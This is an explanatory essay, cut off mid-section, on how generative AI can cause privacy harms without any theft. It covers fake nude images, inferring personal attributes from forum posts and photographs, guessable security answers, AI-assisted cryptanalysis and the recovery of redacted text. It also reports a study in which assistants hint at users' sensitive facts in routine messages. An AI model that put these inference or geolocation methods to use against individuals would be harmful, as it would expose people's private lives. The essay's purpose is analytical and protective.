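# When Generative AI Makes Stealing Private Information Unnecessary

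## What it means for AI to replace a stolen secret

Generative AI, such as a chatbot or an image generator, is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or sound and then produces new material of the same kind. With it, a person may no longer have to steal anything to do certain kinds of harm. Passwords, encryption and locked filing cabinets prevent harm only when the attacker needs something they protect, such as a photograph, a fact or a code. If a generative model (the trained program itself) can make a good enough replacement from public material, the attacker can do the same harm without getting past any of these protections.

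The theft of celebrities' private photographs in 2014 followed the older pattern, in which thieves use stolen credentials to reach private material that already exists in someone's account. After the pictures leaked that September, Apple blamed "a very targeted attack on user names, passwords and security questions" (*Update to Celebrity Photo Investigation*, 2014). One man had spent almost two years sending emails that appeared to come from Apple or Google and asked for log-in details. He got into at least 50 iCloud and 72 Gmail accounts and received 18 months in prison, though investigators had no evidence that he leaked the pictures himself, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Pennsylvania Man Sentenced Today to 18 Months in Federal Prison*). Prosecutors said a second man had used similar emails to get the log-ins for more than 300 accounts, Fortune (2016) reported.

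Someone who wants to circulate a nude picture of a particular person can now make a fake one from an ordinary public photograph. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) counted 181 websites that turn uploaded pictures of real people into fake nude images or videos, some for as little as $1 an image. Together the sites drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The person pictured may never have taken an intimate photograph, and a strong password does not protect them, because the tools need no access to their private accounts.

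### The terms and the test

Protected information is information that someone tries to keep from others by technical, legal or social means, such as the celebrities' photographs or a medical record. Access control is any measure that decides who may see or use stored information, such as a password, encryption or a permission list. A breach occurs when someone gets protected information by defeating or evading access control. Logging in with a stolen password to get such information is therefore a breach, because it evades the control that the password provided. Apple used the word more narrowly in 2014 when it said that none of the cases it had investigated resulted from a breach of its own systems. Its statement was accurate in that narrower sense, since the attackers entered real passwords.

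A threat model describes the attackers a defense should stop: what they want, what they can get hold of and what they can do with it. For a private photo archive in 2014, the obvious attacker was someone trying to get into the account. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a different attacker, who has a collection of texts that people have written, perhaps copied from a public forum, and access to an off-the-shelf large language model, which is a generative model for text. This attacker wants to know the writers' ages, incomes and home towns, and does not have to guess a password.

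Substitution means using a generative model and public material to cause a harm that used to require protected information. A case qualifies if it meets both conditions of a counterfactual test. First, without generative models, the attacker would have needed protected information to cause the harm. Second, with a model, the attacker can cause the same harm using only public information.

The test applies to each harm separately, because one theft can cause several. The thieves of 2014 exposed what their victims' bodies really looked like and also humiliated them. A fake can only humiliate, but the fact that the picture is false does little to lessen that harm. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, said of deepfake abuse that "there is nothing fake about the harm it causes", as UN News (2026) reported.

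"Required" has to mean something like "required for anyone without unusual skill, money or time". A skilled retoucher could fake a nude photograph long before image generators existed, and a patient detective could work out a stranger's home town from forum posts, but such harms were rare because they took so much labor. Substitution is therefore a matter of degree. A model that does an expert's work for a dollar changes who can do the harm, even if the harm was already possible. The definition's boundary is blurry, but probably no useful definition could avoid that.

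The starting material also has to be public. Staab and colleagues point out that the texts their attacker uses could also be illegally obtained chat logs. In that case a breach has already happened, and the model only makes it worse.

### What each form needs in order to work

An inference, meaning an undisclosed fact that someone works out from disclosed ones, has to be true to replace a stolen secret. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a forum user complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver. A stalker can use the answer only if it is correct. A stronger password on the forum account would not prevent the inference, because the comment was public. Leaving fewer clues, or misleading ones, would help. False inferences can also do harm, for instance when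 an employer believes one, but that harm doesn't depend on learning anyone's secret.

A synthesized likeness is an artificial image, video or voice recording that passes for a real, identifiable person. It must be convincing but need not be true. If somebody passes a fake nude of a colleague around an office, the victim could not have prevented it by leaving misleading clues, as the forum writer might, because the picture doesn't rely on any hidden fact. It helps if the image generator refuses the request (xAI's Grok became notorious in early 2026 for not refusing) or if a platform takes the picture down. How convincing the likeness must be depends on its purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive. A recognizable face may be enough to humiliate someone, even when viewers suspect the image is fake.

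In a reconstruction, an attacker produces the content of a particular secret or withheld document without having seen it. The result must match the original, and for a password the match must be exact. A long, randomly chosen password is unrelated to anything public, so a model has no basis for guessing it, and it remains as secure against reconstruction as before. The answer to a security question, however, may be public. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, show a case in which ChatGPT's "deep research" feature, which searches the web and compiles what it finds, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Websites often use a pet's name to check the identity of people who have forgotten their passwords. The model found a published fact rather than reconstructing a secret, but the result could be the same for the account's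 owner. The remedy is to stop using such facts as secrets.

An imitated proof of identity succeeds when the verifier, the person or system that decides whether a claimed identity or document is genuine, accepts it. According to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, criminals have authorized bank transfers by imitating the account owner's voice or likeness. Such an imitation only has to pass the bank's check, even if it would not fool the owner's family. The bank can change that check, for example by calling the customer back on a number it already has. Encrypting the bank's recordings of customers' voices guards against theft of those recordings, but it does not stop an imitator who works from a video the customer posted online.

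### When the model already holds the secret

A model can also reveal protected information because that information was in its training data. Researchers call this memorization, and it can be word-for-word or approximate. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes approximate memorization as producing the same content in different words.

Memorization is another way of getting access to a secret, so it doesn't count as substitution. Mireshghallah and Li cite a finding that one large archive of web pages, which several developers use for training, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. If a model repeats one of those keys, it leaks a secret that had already passed from its owner to a web page and then into the training data. The owner can cancel the key, and a developer can remove it from the training data. Neither remedy would help the commuter in Melbourne, who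 never published a home town that could be removed. Staab and colleagues distinguish memorization, which is limited to what was in the training data, from inference, which a model can perform on any text that someone shows it. They also checked their test material and found that the models had memorized only a few common web addresses and quotations from it.

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have overstated the danger that models will repeat text word for word from the huge general collections they first train on. They take the danger more seriously in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized collection. They cite one estimate that fine-tuning raises memorization rates from at most 5 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. Their larger complaint is that the focus on memorization draws attention away from other privacy risks. They sort privacy incidents partly by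 the role the model plays: a data store that repeats its training data, an inference engine that works out personal attributes, or a search engine that gathers scattered public facts.

They then sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by topic. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4 percent of the papers, and exposure of users' chats, for instance through a breach at the provider, for 43.6 percent. Another 5.8 percent covered inference of personal attributes, 2.0 percent covered leaks through AI agents and retrieved documents, and 0.2 percent, or two or three papers, covered the gathering of public facts.

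The count has weaknesses. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and a final check of 50 found that it had sorted 96 percent correctly. A sample that small shows almost nothing about a category that makes up one paper in 500. The sorting rules also inflate the chat exposure category by including general techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. No category covers synthesized likenesses or imitated proofs of identity, so the figures cannot show whether researchers neglect those. Still, 5.8 percent is low enough that a different sorting would probably not overturn the finding on inference. Mireshghallah and Li add that a significant portion of even this share deals with techniques that predate large language models.

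### What a name gives away

In practice, it can be very hard to tell whether a model has memorized a fact about someone or inferred it. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 EU residents test what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would produce about them from their full names. Each participant chose three of 50 features, such as eye color or employer, and entered the true answers. The software then had the model complete short statements about the participant, in several wordings, and ranked its answers.

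The model's top answer was right 45 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 60 percent or higher on 11 of the 50 features, including sex or gender (94 percent), sexual orientation (about 83 percent) and native language (about 77 percent). It was right about dates of birth only 4 percent of the time and never right about height.

Part of this looks like memory. Accuracy was 60.8 percent for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2 percent for the rest. But of the people who tested occupation, 83 percent had it online, and the model got it right for only 7 percent. Sex or gender was also usually online, but it can often be inferred from a first name. So the gap may partly reflect which kinds of facts people post. Other results suggest that the model inferred facts from the name itself. Accuracy was 50.3 percent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or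 cultural background, and 28.4 percent among those who thought it did not. Some correct answers probably came from neither memory nor inference. For example, one of the 11 features was the number of people the participant had killed, and GPT-4o was right for seven of the eight who tested it, presumably by answering zero.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model was not simply guessing, because it did fairly well even on minority traits such as blue eyes, where a model that always answered "brown" would fail. Their method weakens this argument somewhat. They gave the model the first two letters of each true answer, mixed in with 20 random letter pairs. Every random pair contained a vowel, so the "bl" of "blue" could only come from the true answer. The scoring subtracts a baseline for an unnamed person, which should cancel some of this help. A stranger who had only the name would not have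 these letters.

Memory is easier to establish for famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave public figures' dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, and the chance of guessing a full date is below 1 in 35,000. For everyone else, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, conclude that the output alone cannot show where an answer came from. A correct answer looks the same whether the model memorized a record, inferred the fact from cues, combined indirect traces in its training data or fell back on what is common in the population. Public prominence is only a rough guide to what a model has retained. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that citations explain about a third of the variation in whether a model recognizes a researcher. Memory can also affect answers when a model is given a text to reason from. *When the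 Text Is Silent* (2026) gave models invented profiles of real public figures and found that prominent names could bias the models' judgments.

Anyone who wants to stop these answers needs to know what causes them. If GPT-4o memorized someone's profile page, OpenAI could in principle train the next model without that page. If it inferred from a Portuguese surname that someone speaks Portuguese, there is no record to delete, and anyone who sees the name can make the same inference.

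## Which secrets can be reconstructed and which cannot

A person's name narrows down their native language a good deal and their height hardly at all, which probably helps to explain GPT-4o's uneven results in Staufer and Morehouse's test. Secrets in general work the same way. An attacker can reconstruct a secret only so far as public material narrows down what it could be. A better model makes better use of that material, but it can't supply information that the material lacks. (Whatever the model learned in training counts as public material here, provided the secret itself was not in it.)

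### The chance of a correct guess

An attacker who gets a single guess does best by naming the value that is most probable given everything public, and the chance of success is that value's probability. *A Framework for Non-Asymptotic Quantum Information Theory* (2012) gives this result for any observer who has some information about an unknown quantity. *An Improved Robust Fuzzy Extractor* (2008) points out that even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot beat this limit.

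Cryptographers express this chance in bits and call the result conditional min-entropy. If *X* is the secret and *y* is the public material, then

*H*(*X* | *y*) = −log₂ max *P*(*x* | *y*)

where the maximum runs over every value *x* that the secret could have. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A secret with 10 bits is as hard to guess in one try as ten coin tosses in a row, which is about one chance in 1,000, and each further bit halves the chance. At zero bits the attacker is certain to be right.

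A six-digit code that a machine picks at random has a million equally likely values, or about 20 bits of entropy, so any model has a one in a million chance of guessing it on the first try. An attacker could not improve that chance by giving the model every message the code's owner ever wrote, because the messages would contain nothing about the code. Extra guesses raise the chance only in proportion to their number, so a lock that allows ten tries gives the attacker one chance in 100,000.

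A birthday starts out much weaker, with about a one in 365 chance of being guessed, or 8.5 bits. If a friend writes "happy birthday!" on the person's public page, and such greetings appear on the right date 95 percent of the time, only 0.07 bits remain, which is almost no protection. A reader can infer the date from the greeting without a model.

A random 128-bit key, a string of 128 ones and zeros, is at the other extreme. The chance of guessing it is one in 3.4 × 10³⁸, and as with the door code, no text about the owner makes it easier to guess. This assumes that the attacker has nothing made with the key, such as an encrypted file.

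Min-entropy is more useful here than the more familiar Shannon entropy, which averages over all the values a secret could have and can make a weak secret look strong. If half of a service's users choose the same password and the other half use random 128-bit strings, the Shannon entropy of a user's password is 65 bits, which seems very safe. But an attacker who tries the popular password succeeds half the time, so the min-entropy is one bit.

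Averaging over people can hide weakness too. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) notes that there is no unique definition of conditional min-entropy. A common version averages the best chance over everything the attacker might observe:

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −log₂ Σ *P*(*y*) · max *P*(*x* | *y*)

If half of a site's users have a public birthday greeting that is always right and the other half have no greeting, this formula gives almost exactly one bit of protection for the group. But no individual user has one bit, since half have no protection and half have 8.5 bits. The version without averaging is therefore the right one for a particular person's secret.

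Real attackers usually do worse than the formula's limit because they don't know the true probabilities and some of what they find is wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extended the measure to cover side information from social networks and blogs that may be inaccurate, misleading or outdated. A stalker who relies on an old post about a previous dog may do worse than one who guesses the most common dog name. An experiment can therefore prove that a secret was weak if a model guesses it, but a failed guess does not prove that the secret is safe, because a better guesser might come closer to the limit.

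### Passwords and security questions

*Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) describes the passwords people make up as "far from uniform", meaning that some are much more likely than others. Joseph Bonneau measured this in *The Science of Guessing* (2012), using anonymized data on the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. The passwords gave fewer than 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries a few popular choices on many accounts at the log-in page, and about 20 bits against one who can make unlimited guesses, for instance on a stolen file of scrambled passwords. A random 12-character password from an ordinary keyboard has nearly 79 bits.

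Bonneau's attacker knows nothing about any particular user. Public facts about a person could narrow the guesses further, since people use the names of their children and football clubs in passwords. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models can likely help with such targeted guessing by gathering facts about the victim and tailoring guesses to those facts. The argument is plausible but comes without a measured success rate. It also covers attackers who have already taken a scrambled password from a breached database, in which case the model helps finish a breach rather than making one unnecessary.

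Direct tests have so far been of little help. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) asked three open models to suggest likely passwords without special training for the task, and they did poorly. The models, TinyLlama, Falcon-RW-1B and Flan-T5-Small, were tiny even by that year's standards. By the reasoning above, their failure is very weak evidence of whether a leading model of late 2026 would fail.

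How well older, specialized software guesses passwords depends on what the attacker already knows. In *Targeted Online Password Guessing* (2016), Ding Wang and colleagues got into more than 73 percent of ordinary users' accounts in simulated attacks of up to 100 guesses. For that result, the software needed personal details and a leaked password that the same user had chosen for another site. People reuse passwords with small changes, so a leaked password helps an attacker far more than a hobby or a home town does, but the attacker still depends on a breach to get it.

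Security questions are weaker than passwords because the answers are facts about a person's life, often ones that many people share. Bonneau and colleagues at Google studied hundreds of millions of answers in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015). Guessing "pizza" as an English-speaking user's favorite food had a 19.7 percent chance of being right, equivalent to 2.3 bits of security. Some users gave false answers to protect themselves, but many of them chose the same false answers, which made guessing easier.

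Knowing the person helps an attacker more on questions whose answers vary more. In *It's No Secret* (2009), Schechter, Brush and Egelman tested the questions of four large email providers and found that acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17 percent of the answers. The example of the pet cat's name suggests that a stranger with a model that searches the web is now closer to knowing what an acquaintance knows. In the most famous case, a student got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice president, in 2008 by looking up the answers to her recovery questions online without a model.

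Palin's answers were already public, so the student had no secret to reconstruct. Her biography was easy to find because she was famous. A model can extend the same search to people whose details are scattered across old forum posts and club newsletters.

The long-standing defense for both kinds of credential is to have a machine generate the secret at random. A password manager can fill in "kR7#vmQ2" as someone's favorite food, so the answer has nothing to do with what that person eats. Passkeys go further by replacing the password with a cryptographic key, which leaves the user nothing to choose.

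### Cryptographic keys

Even a randomly chosen key can sometimes be reconstructed in principle. In public-key cryptography, which protects most web traffic, each user has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that must stay secret. The public key mathematically determines the private one. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

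By the measure above, the private key has zero bits of conditional min-entropy, because an attacker with unlimited computing power would get it right every time. The key is safe only because finding it takes too much computation. Something similar is true of the random 128-bit key once an attacker has a long enough file encrypted with it, since usually only one key will decrypt the file into sensible text. There are still far too many possible keys for the attacker to try them all.

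Working out a private key is a breach because it defeats encryption directly, but it also limits the claim that a random secret is safe from any model. A model can find a faster way to calculate a secret if public material determines it, though it cannot guess the secret otherwise.

In 2026 models began to do this. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, into its two primes, and estimates that a key that size is about as strong as a 74-bit random key. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the factoring of a larger, 896-bit challenge number with help from Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that 2,048-bit keys, a common size, were still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*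 (Kovacs, 2026) again described 2,048-bit keys as secure.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. An Anthropic model, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

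In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they were there all along. The companies did not say which systems they meant, but they said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers as well.

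It is still unclear how bad this is. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency also suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, which suggests that RSA is not completely broken. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

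In November Anthropic shared separate results on attacking structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of the replacement standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack "falls far short" of compromising those standards. The attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The panel still asked NIST to standardize more systems with varied designs, in case one family fails.

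The two kinds of protection differ partly in how long they last. A random door code that leaves no trace in public will be as hard to guess in 2040 as it is now. An encrypted message that someone copies today may become readable later, and the National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting such messages.

### Withheld documents and redacted text

A document is harder to reconstruct than its predictable language suggests. Suppose a model could predict each next word of a secret memo correctly half the time, given all the words before it. Each word would then have only one bit of min-entropy, but a 100-word passage would have about 100 bits, so the chance of guessing it all correctly would be roughly one in 10³⁰.

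Whether a model can reconstruct a secret report depends on how much detail the attacker needs, which is rarely every word. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an inspector found fault with a hospital. There are only two possible answers, and public complaints may make one much more likely. The model may be able to infer the verdict nearly always, the inspector's main reasons sometimes, and the exact wording never.

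A model asked for the whole report will still produce one, with section numbers and a convincing tone. But this is a plausible fake, which resembles what such reports usually contain, rather than a faithful reconstruction of what is in this one. The two can look identical, and the fake may even read better, since real documents contain odd facts that nobody would have predicted. Those facts are often why the document is kept secret.

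A redacted document, with parts blacked out or removed before release, gives a guesser more to work with because the surrounding sentences remain, and sometimes traces of the missing words do too. In 2004 the researchers David Naccache and Claire Whelan tried to recover a blacked-out word in a declassified US intelligence briefing without access to the original. Only 1,530 dictionary words fit the gap, grammar cut these to 346, and the context led them to "Egyptian".

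*Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2023) showed that the problem had survived into modern software. The researchers examined 11 popular redaction tools and found that the tools left information about the missing text in the layout of the page, even when they deleted the text itself. The researchers used this information to recover hundreds of redactions, mainly names, from real documents. This worked because a name is short and comes from a limited list. A missing paragraph would have far more possible contents, and its layout would narrow them down much less.

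When a language model correctly fills a gap in a text, it may be recalling the answer from memory. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Kent Chang and colleagues removed a character's name from short passages of novels and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The passages contained no other names, and human readers who had only the passage got none right. GPT-4 was right for 98 percent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It had evidently learned the book, and skill at reading context would not let it do as well on a memo that was never published.

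Court rulings are a fairer test, because the published text never contained the names. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2024) tested whether models could identify the people in anonymized decisions of Switzerland's highest court. Even the best models struggled with the rulings, though models often succeeded on a comparison set of anonymized Wikipedia articles about well-known people. The paper describes the risk as minimal in most cases "for now". Those models are several generations old and generally had to work from the ruling alone. A current model that can search news archives would have much more public material, so the result offers little reassurance.

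An outsider can test some guesses about a withheld text without seeing it. They can try a guessed password on the account, or bake the cake from a reconstructed recipe to see if it works. If a guess names a witness, a journalist can call that person. But a guess about what two ministers said to each other in a closed room may have no consequences that an outsider can check. In that case, it stays a guess until somebody releases the record.

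Getting the same answer from a model many times is poor evidence that the answer is correct, because every repetition relies on the same patterns about what is typical. It would be better to test the method on similar documents whose originals are available, and use the success rate as an estimate for the document in question. The test documents would have to be new to the model, or the result would repeat the problem with *Alice*. They would also have to be as surprising as the document being reconstructed, which is hard to judge without having read it.

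The holder of the original can tell at once whether a guess is right, but their response can reveal the answer. If an agency denied every wrong guess, declining to comment on a guess would confirm it. US agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that the requested records exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response, after a ship in a 1970s case about the CIA. This policy becomes more useful when anyone can produce hundreds of guesses.

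An attacker who can't check a reconstruction gains much less than someone who stole the document. A trader, for example, would be foolish to bet heavily on an invented earnings report. But the report might still deceive other traders. It would then do harm because people believed it, as a synthesized likeness can, whether or not it matched the real report.

### Trade secrets and lawful discovery

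The law allows competitors to discover some of a company's secrets. A trade secret, such as a recipe or a manufacturing method, is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. United States law forbids getting it by "improper means", including theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition" from that term. European Union law also permits independent discovery and taking apart a lawfully acquired product.

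Trade secret law lets others find and use the same information honestly so that inventors still have a reason to seek patents. An inventor can apply for a patent to stop everyone else from using an invention, but must publish how it works, and the right normally ends after 20 years. A trade secret can last forever, and the public learns nothing. If it also excluded people who found the same thing honestly, few inventors would accept a patent's conditions. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court let states protect trade secrets alongside the patent system partly because trade secret protection is much weaker, and named independent invention and reverse engineering as things it does not prevent.

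A bakery that works out a rival's recipe from the label, published food chemistry and a model's suggestions has probably done nothing unlawful. As in the counterfactual test at the beginning, the bakery would once have needed a thief or a great deal of laboratory time and now needs neither, but here the law treats the result as competition. The rival has suffered a real loss, but it never had a right to be protected from it.

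An owner can also lose a trade secret claim because the information is too easy for others to find or work out. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, information does not qualify as a trade secret if others can readily ascertain it by proper means. The official comment gives the example of information "available in trade journals, reference books, or published materials". Courts also look at how much time, money and skill it would take to work the information out. If the effort is small, the owner loses the trade secret claim even against a former employee who copied the file, though a contract or a law against computer intrusion may still apply.

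AI could make this matter far more than it has, because what counts as "readily" ascertainable depends on the tools that people in a trade ordinarily have. If any competitor can rent a model that derives a formula from published papers in an afternoon, the formula begins to look readily ascertainable, whatever it cost to develop. Patents likewise require that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) argues that once skilled people routinely work with inventive machines, more and more will be obvious to them.

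Proof is a weak point in the argument. By the time of a trial, the court and the experts who would show that a model can find the secret already know it. The experts therefore know which question to ask and which of the model's 50 answers to keep. A competitor without that knowledge might have needed a year of experiments to choose among the 50. A fair test would have to include the time and money those experiments would take, and use a model whose training data ended before the secret leaked. Employees sometimes paste confidential material into chatbots, as Samsung's engineers did with source code in 2023, so a later model might have been trained on the secret.

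Information visible in public can still be legally protected. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an airplane could be improper, even in public airspace. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) involved something closer to what AI systems do. Compulife sold software for comparing life insurance prices and let anyone request individual quotes from its database through a public website. A competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. The appeals court held that this could be improper even though the quotes were public, because a bot could take far more than any human visitor, and taking enough quotes might amount to taking the secret database itself.

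If other courts follow that reasoning, how much someone collects will matter as well as whether each piece was public. This would not help the bakery's rival, since nobody copied its records, but it could help a company if someone queried its public website a million times to train an imitation. AI developers are in this position. Camilla Hrdy's *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (2025) examines how they sell the public access to models whose workings they want to keep secret, relying in part on contracts that forbid reverse engineering. Such a contract binds the customers who agree to it, but it is disputed whether breaking it also counts as improper means under trade secret law. The answer will determine how freely people can still reverse-engineer products that they use only through a website.

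### The mosaic argument

Governments have long claimed that a collection of individually harmless facts can itself be a secret, so an agency may have to withhold those facts. Lawyers call this the mosaic argument. A federal appeals court accepted it in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a book by a former CIA officer. The court wrote that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a wider view.

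The argument appears most often in disputes over the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions behind a CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s. The Supreme Court let the agency withhold them, and accepted that it may withhold even innocuous-seeming information if a foreign intelligence service could use it to identify a source. The Court reasoned that the agency, unlike the judges, knew the wider context.

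The mosaic theory expresses conditional min-entropy in legal language. A fact that reveals nothing alone may greatly raise the chance of a correct guess when an adversary combines it with public information. The logic is sound, and few critics deny it. Their main objection, which David Pozen set out in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), is that an agency can make this claim about any fact, and nobody outside the agency can disprove it. Judges do not know what else the adversary knows, so they cannot test the claim and tend to defer to the agency. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to let the government close deportation hearings on this ground, partly because the same reasoning could justify closing almost any public proceeding.

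Cheap models strengthen the government's premise. Fitting thousands of scattered facts together once took a staff of analysts, so an agency could assume that only a few foreign states would do it, but now a hobbyist might. The same models could also give judges evidence about whether a document needs to be withheld. The agency could give a model the public material with and without the disputed document, and count how often the model reconstructs the secret each time. Unlike an outsider, the agency can check the reconstructions, because it has the complete record. If the document makes no difference to the count, the case for withholding it is weak.

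Such a test would not fully answer Pozen's objection. An adversary may have information that the agency doesn't know about or may use a better model, and the agency would surely say so. But the test would at least expose the weakest claims, including those in which the model finds the secret without the document. In those cases the public material already reveals the secret, so withholding the document doesn't protect it.

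Some laws restrict secret information regardless of how a person obtained it. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts certain nuclear information from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out alone, so independent discovery is not a defense as it is under trade secret law. In 1979, the government relied on the Act to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article whose author said he had used no classified documents. A judge temporarily blocked publication, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to forbid someone from publishing a secret they put together from public sources.

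## Inferring private facts and identities from public posts

The mosaic argument applies to private people as well as to governments. Someone who writes on a forum under a pseudonym for ten years may mention a commute in one post, a degree in another and a sick dog in a third. Together these details may fit only one person. The user has already published them all, so it is too late to withhold one, as a government agency might try to do.

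### Facts from ordinary writing

In 2023 Staab and colleagues tested what language models could infer from posts of this kind. They picked 520 Reddit profiles at random, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and spent about 112 hours reading them for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine models.

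GPT-4 did best: its first guess matched the human readers' answer 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2 percent of the time. Its first guesses were strongest on sex (97.8 percent) and weakest on income (62.5 percent). Llama-2 7B, a small open model, scored 51 percent overall. The researchers estimated that the models cost about 1/100 as much as human readers and take 1/240 of the time.

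The researchers supplied the "true" answers in this study without asking the Reddit users, so the 85.5 percent figure measures agreement with the researchers' careful judgments. The researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web for harder cases. If a researcher and GPT-4 both assumed that a nurse with a husband must be a woman, but the nurse was a man, the study would count GPT-4's answer as correct.

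Some of the answers also needed little inference. The researchers graded each answer by difficulty, and about a quarter fell into the easiest grade, where the text often states the fact more or less directly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that earlier work used "inference" broadly enough to include such answers. Leaving them out would probably not change the results much. On the five attributes the researchers later used to test anonymization, GPT-4 was right 85.0 percent of the time in the easiest grade and still 69.2 percent in the hardest, though very few answers were that hard.

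### Photographs and assistants' messages

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer studies examine harder material, such as photographs. A photograph can reveal where it was taken even if the owner deletes the GPS coordinates that phones store in the file. *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that deleting them leaves the buildings, plants and road layout in the picture.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71 percent of them within one kilometer of the correct location and 58.48 percent within 25 kilometers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 16.95 percent within one kilometer and 48.38 percent within 25. The cost was under 20 cents a picture. Locating a photograph to within a kilometer is enough to frighten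 someone hiding from a violent former partner, even though it doesn't reveal an address.

The correct answers are much more reliable here than in the Reddit study because each picture came with recorded coordinates. However, all but 46 of the pictures came from existing research collections, which the models may have seen in training. The test also used single pictures without captions, while a real account usually offers more information.

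AI assistants have created a newer kind of leak. Many remember facts about their users and write messages for them, and a message can reveal a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented people. Each assistant received a person's ordinary memories plus some records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. It then answered routine requests, such as one about a hotel booking. A separate model, which could not see the memories, read the reply and offered up to three guesses about the person. The results cover only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive fact.

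When told only to personalize its replies, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the sensitive fact in 10.3 percent of cases, but the guesser got it right in 40.8 percent. When also told not to overshare, the assistant never named the fact, but the guesser was still right in 25.2 percent of cases. Under the same instruction, the guesser was right less often with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (16.2 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (16.3 percent). The clues were mostly attempts to be helpful, such as asking the hotel for a small refrigerator for medication or a meal with less salt.

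The researchers corrected these figures for lucky guesses by subtracting the guesser's success rate on replies from assistants that had no sensitive records. But they generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of the five revealed the fact, so a single message would leak less often. They also told the guesser to look for secrets, whereas a busy hotel clerk has no such instructions. This is a borderline case of substitution because the assistant had access to the secret, even though the recipient did not.

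### Putting a name to an account

Finding the person behind a pseudonym is harder than guessing an age because there are far more possible answers. A good system should also give no answer when its confidence is low. Researchers therefore report both recall, the share of accounts with a true match that the system matches correctly, and precision, the share of the system's answers that are right. A system that answers only when its confidence is very high will have high precision and low recall.

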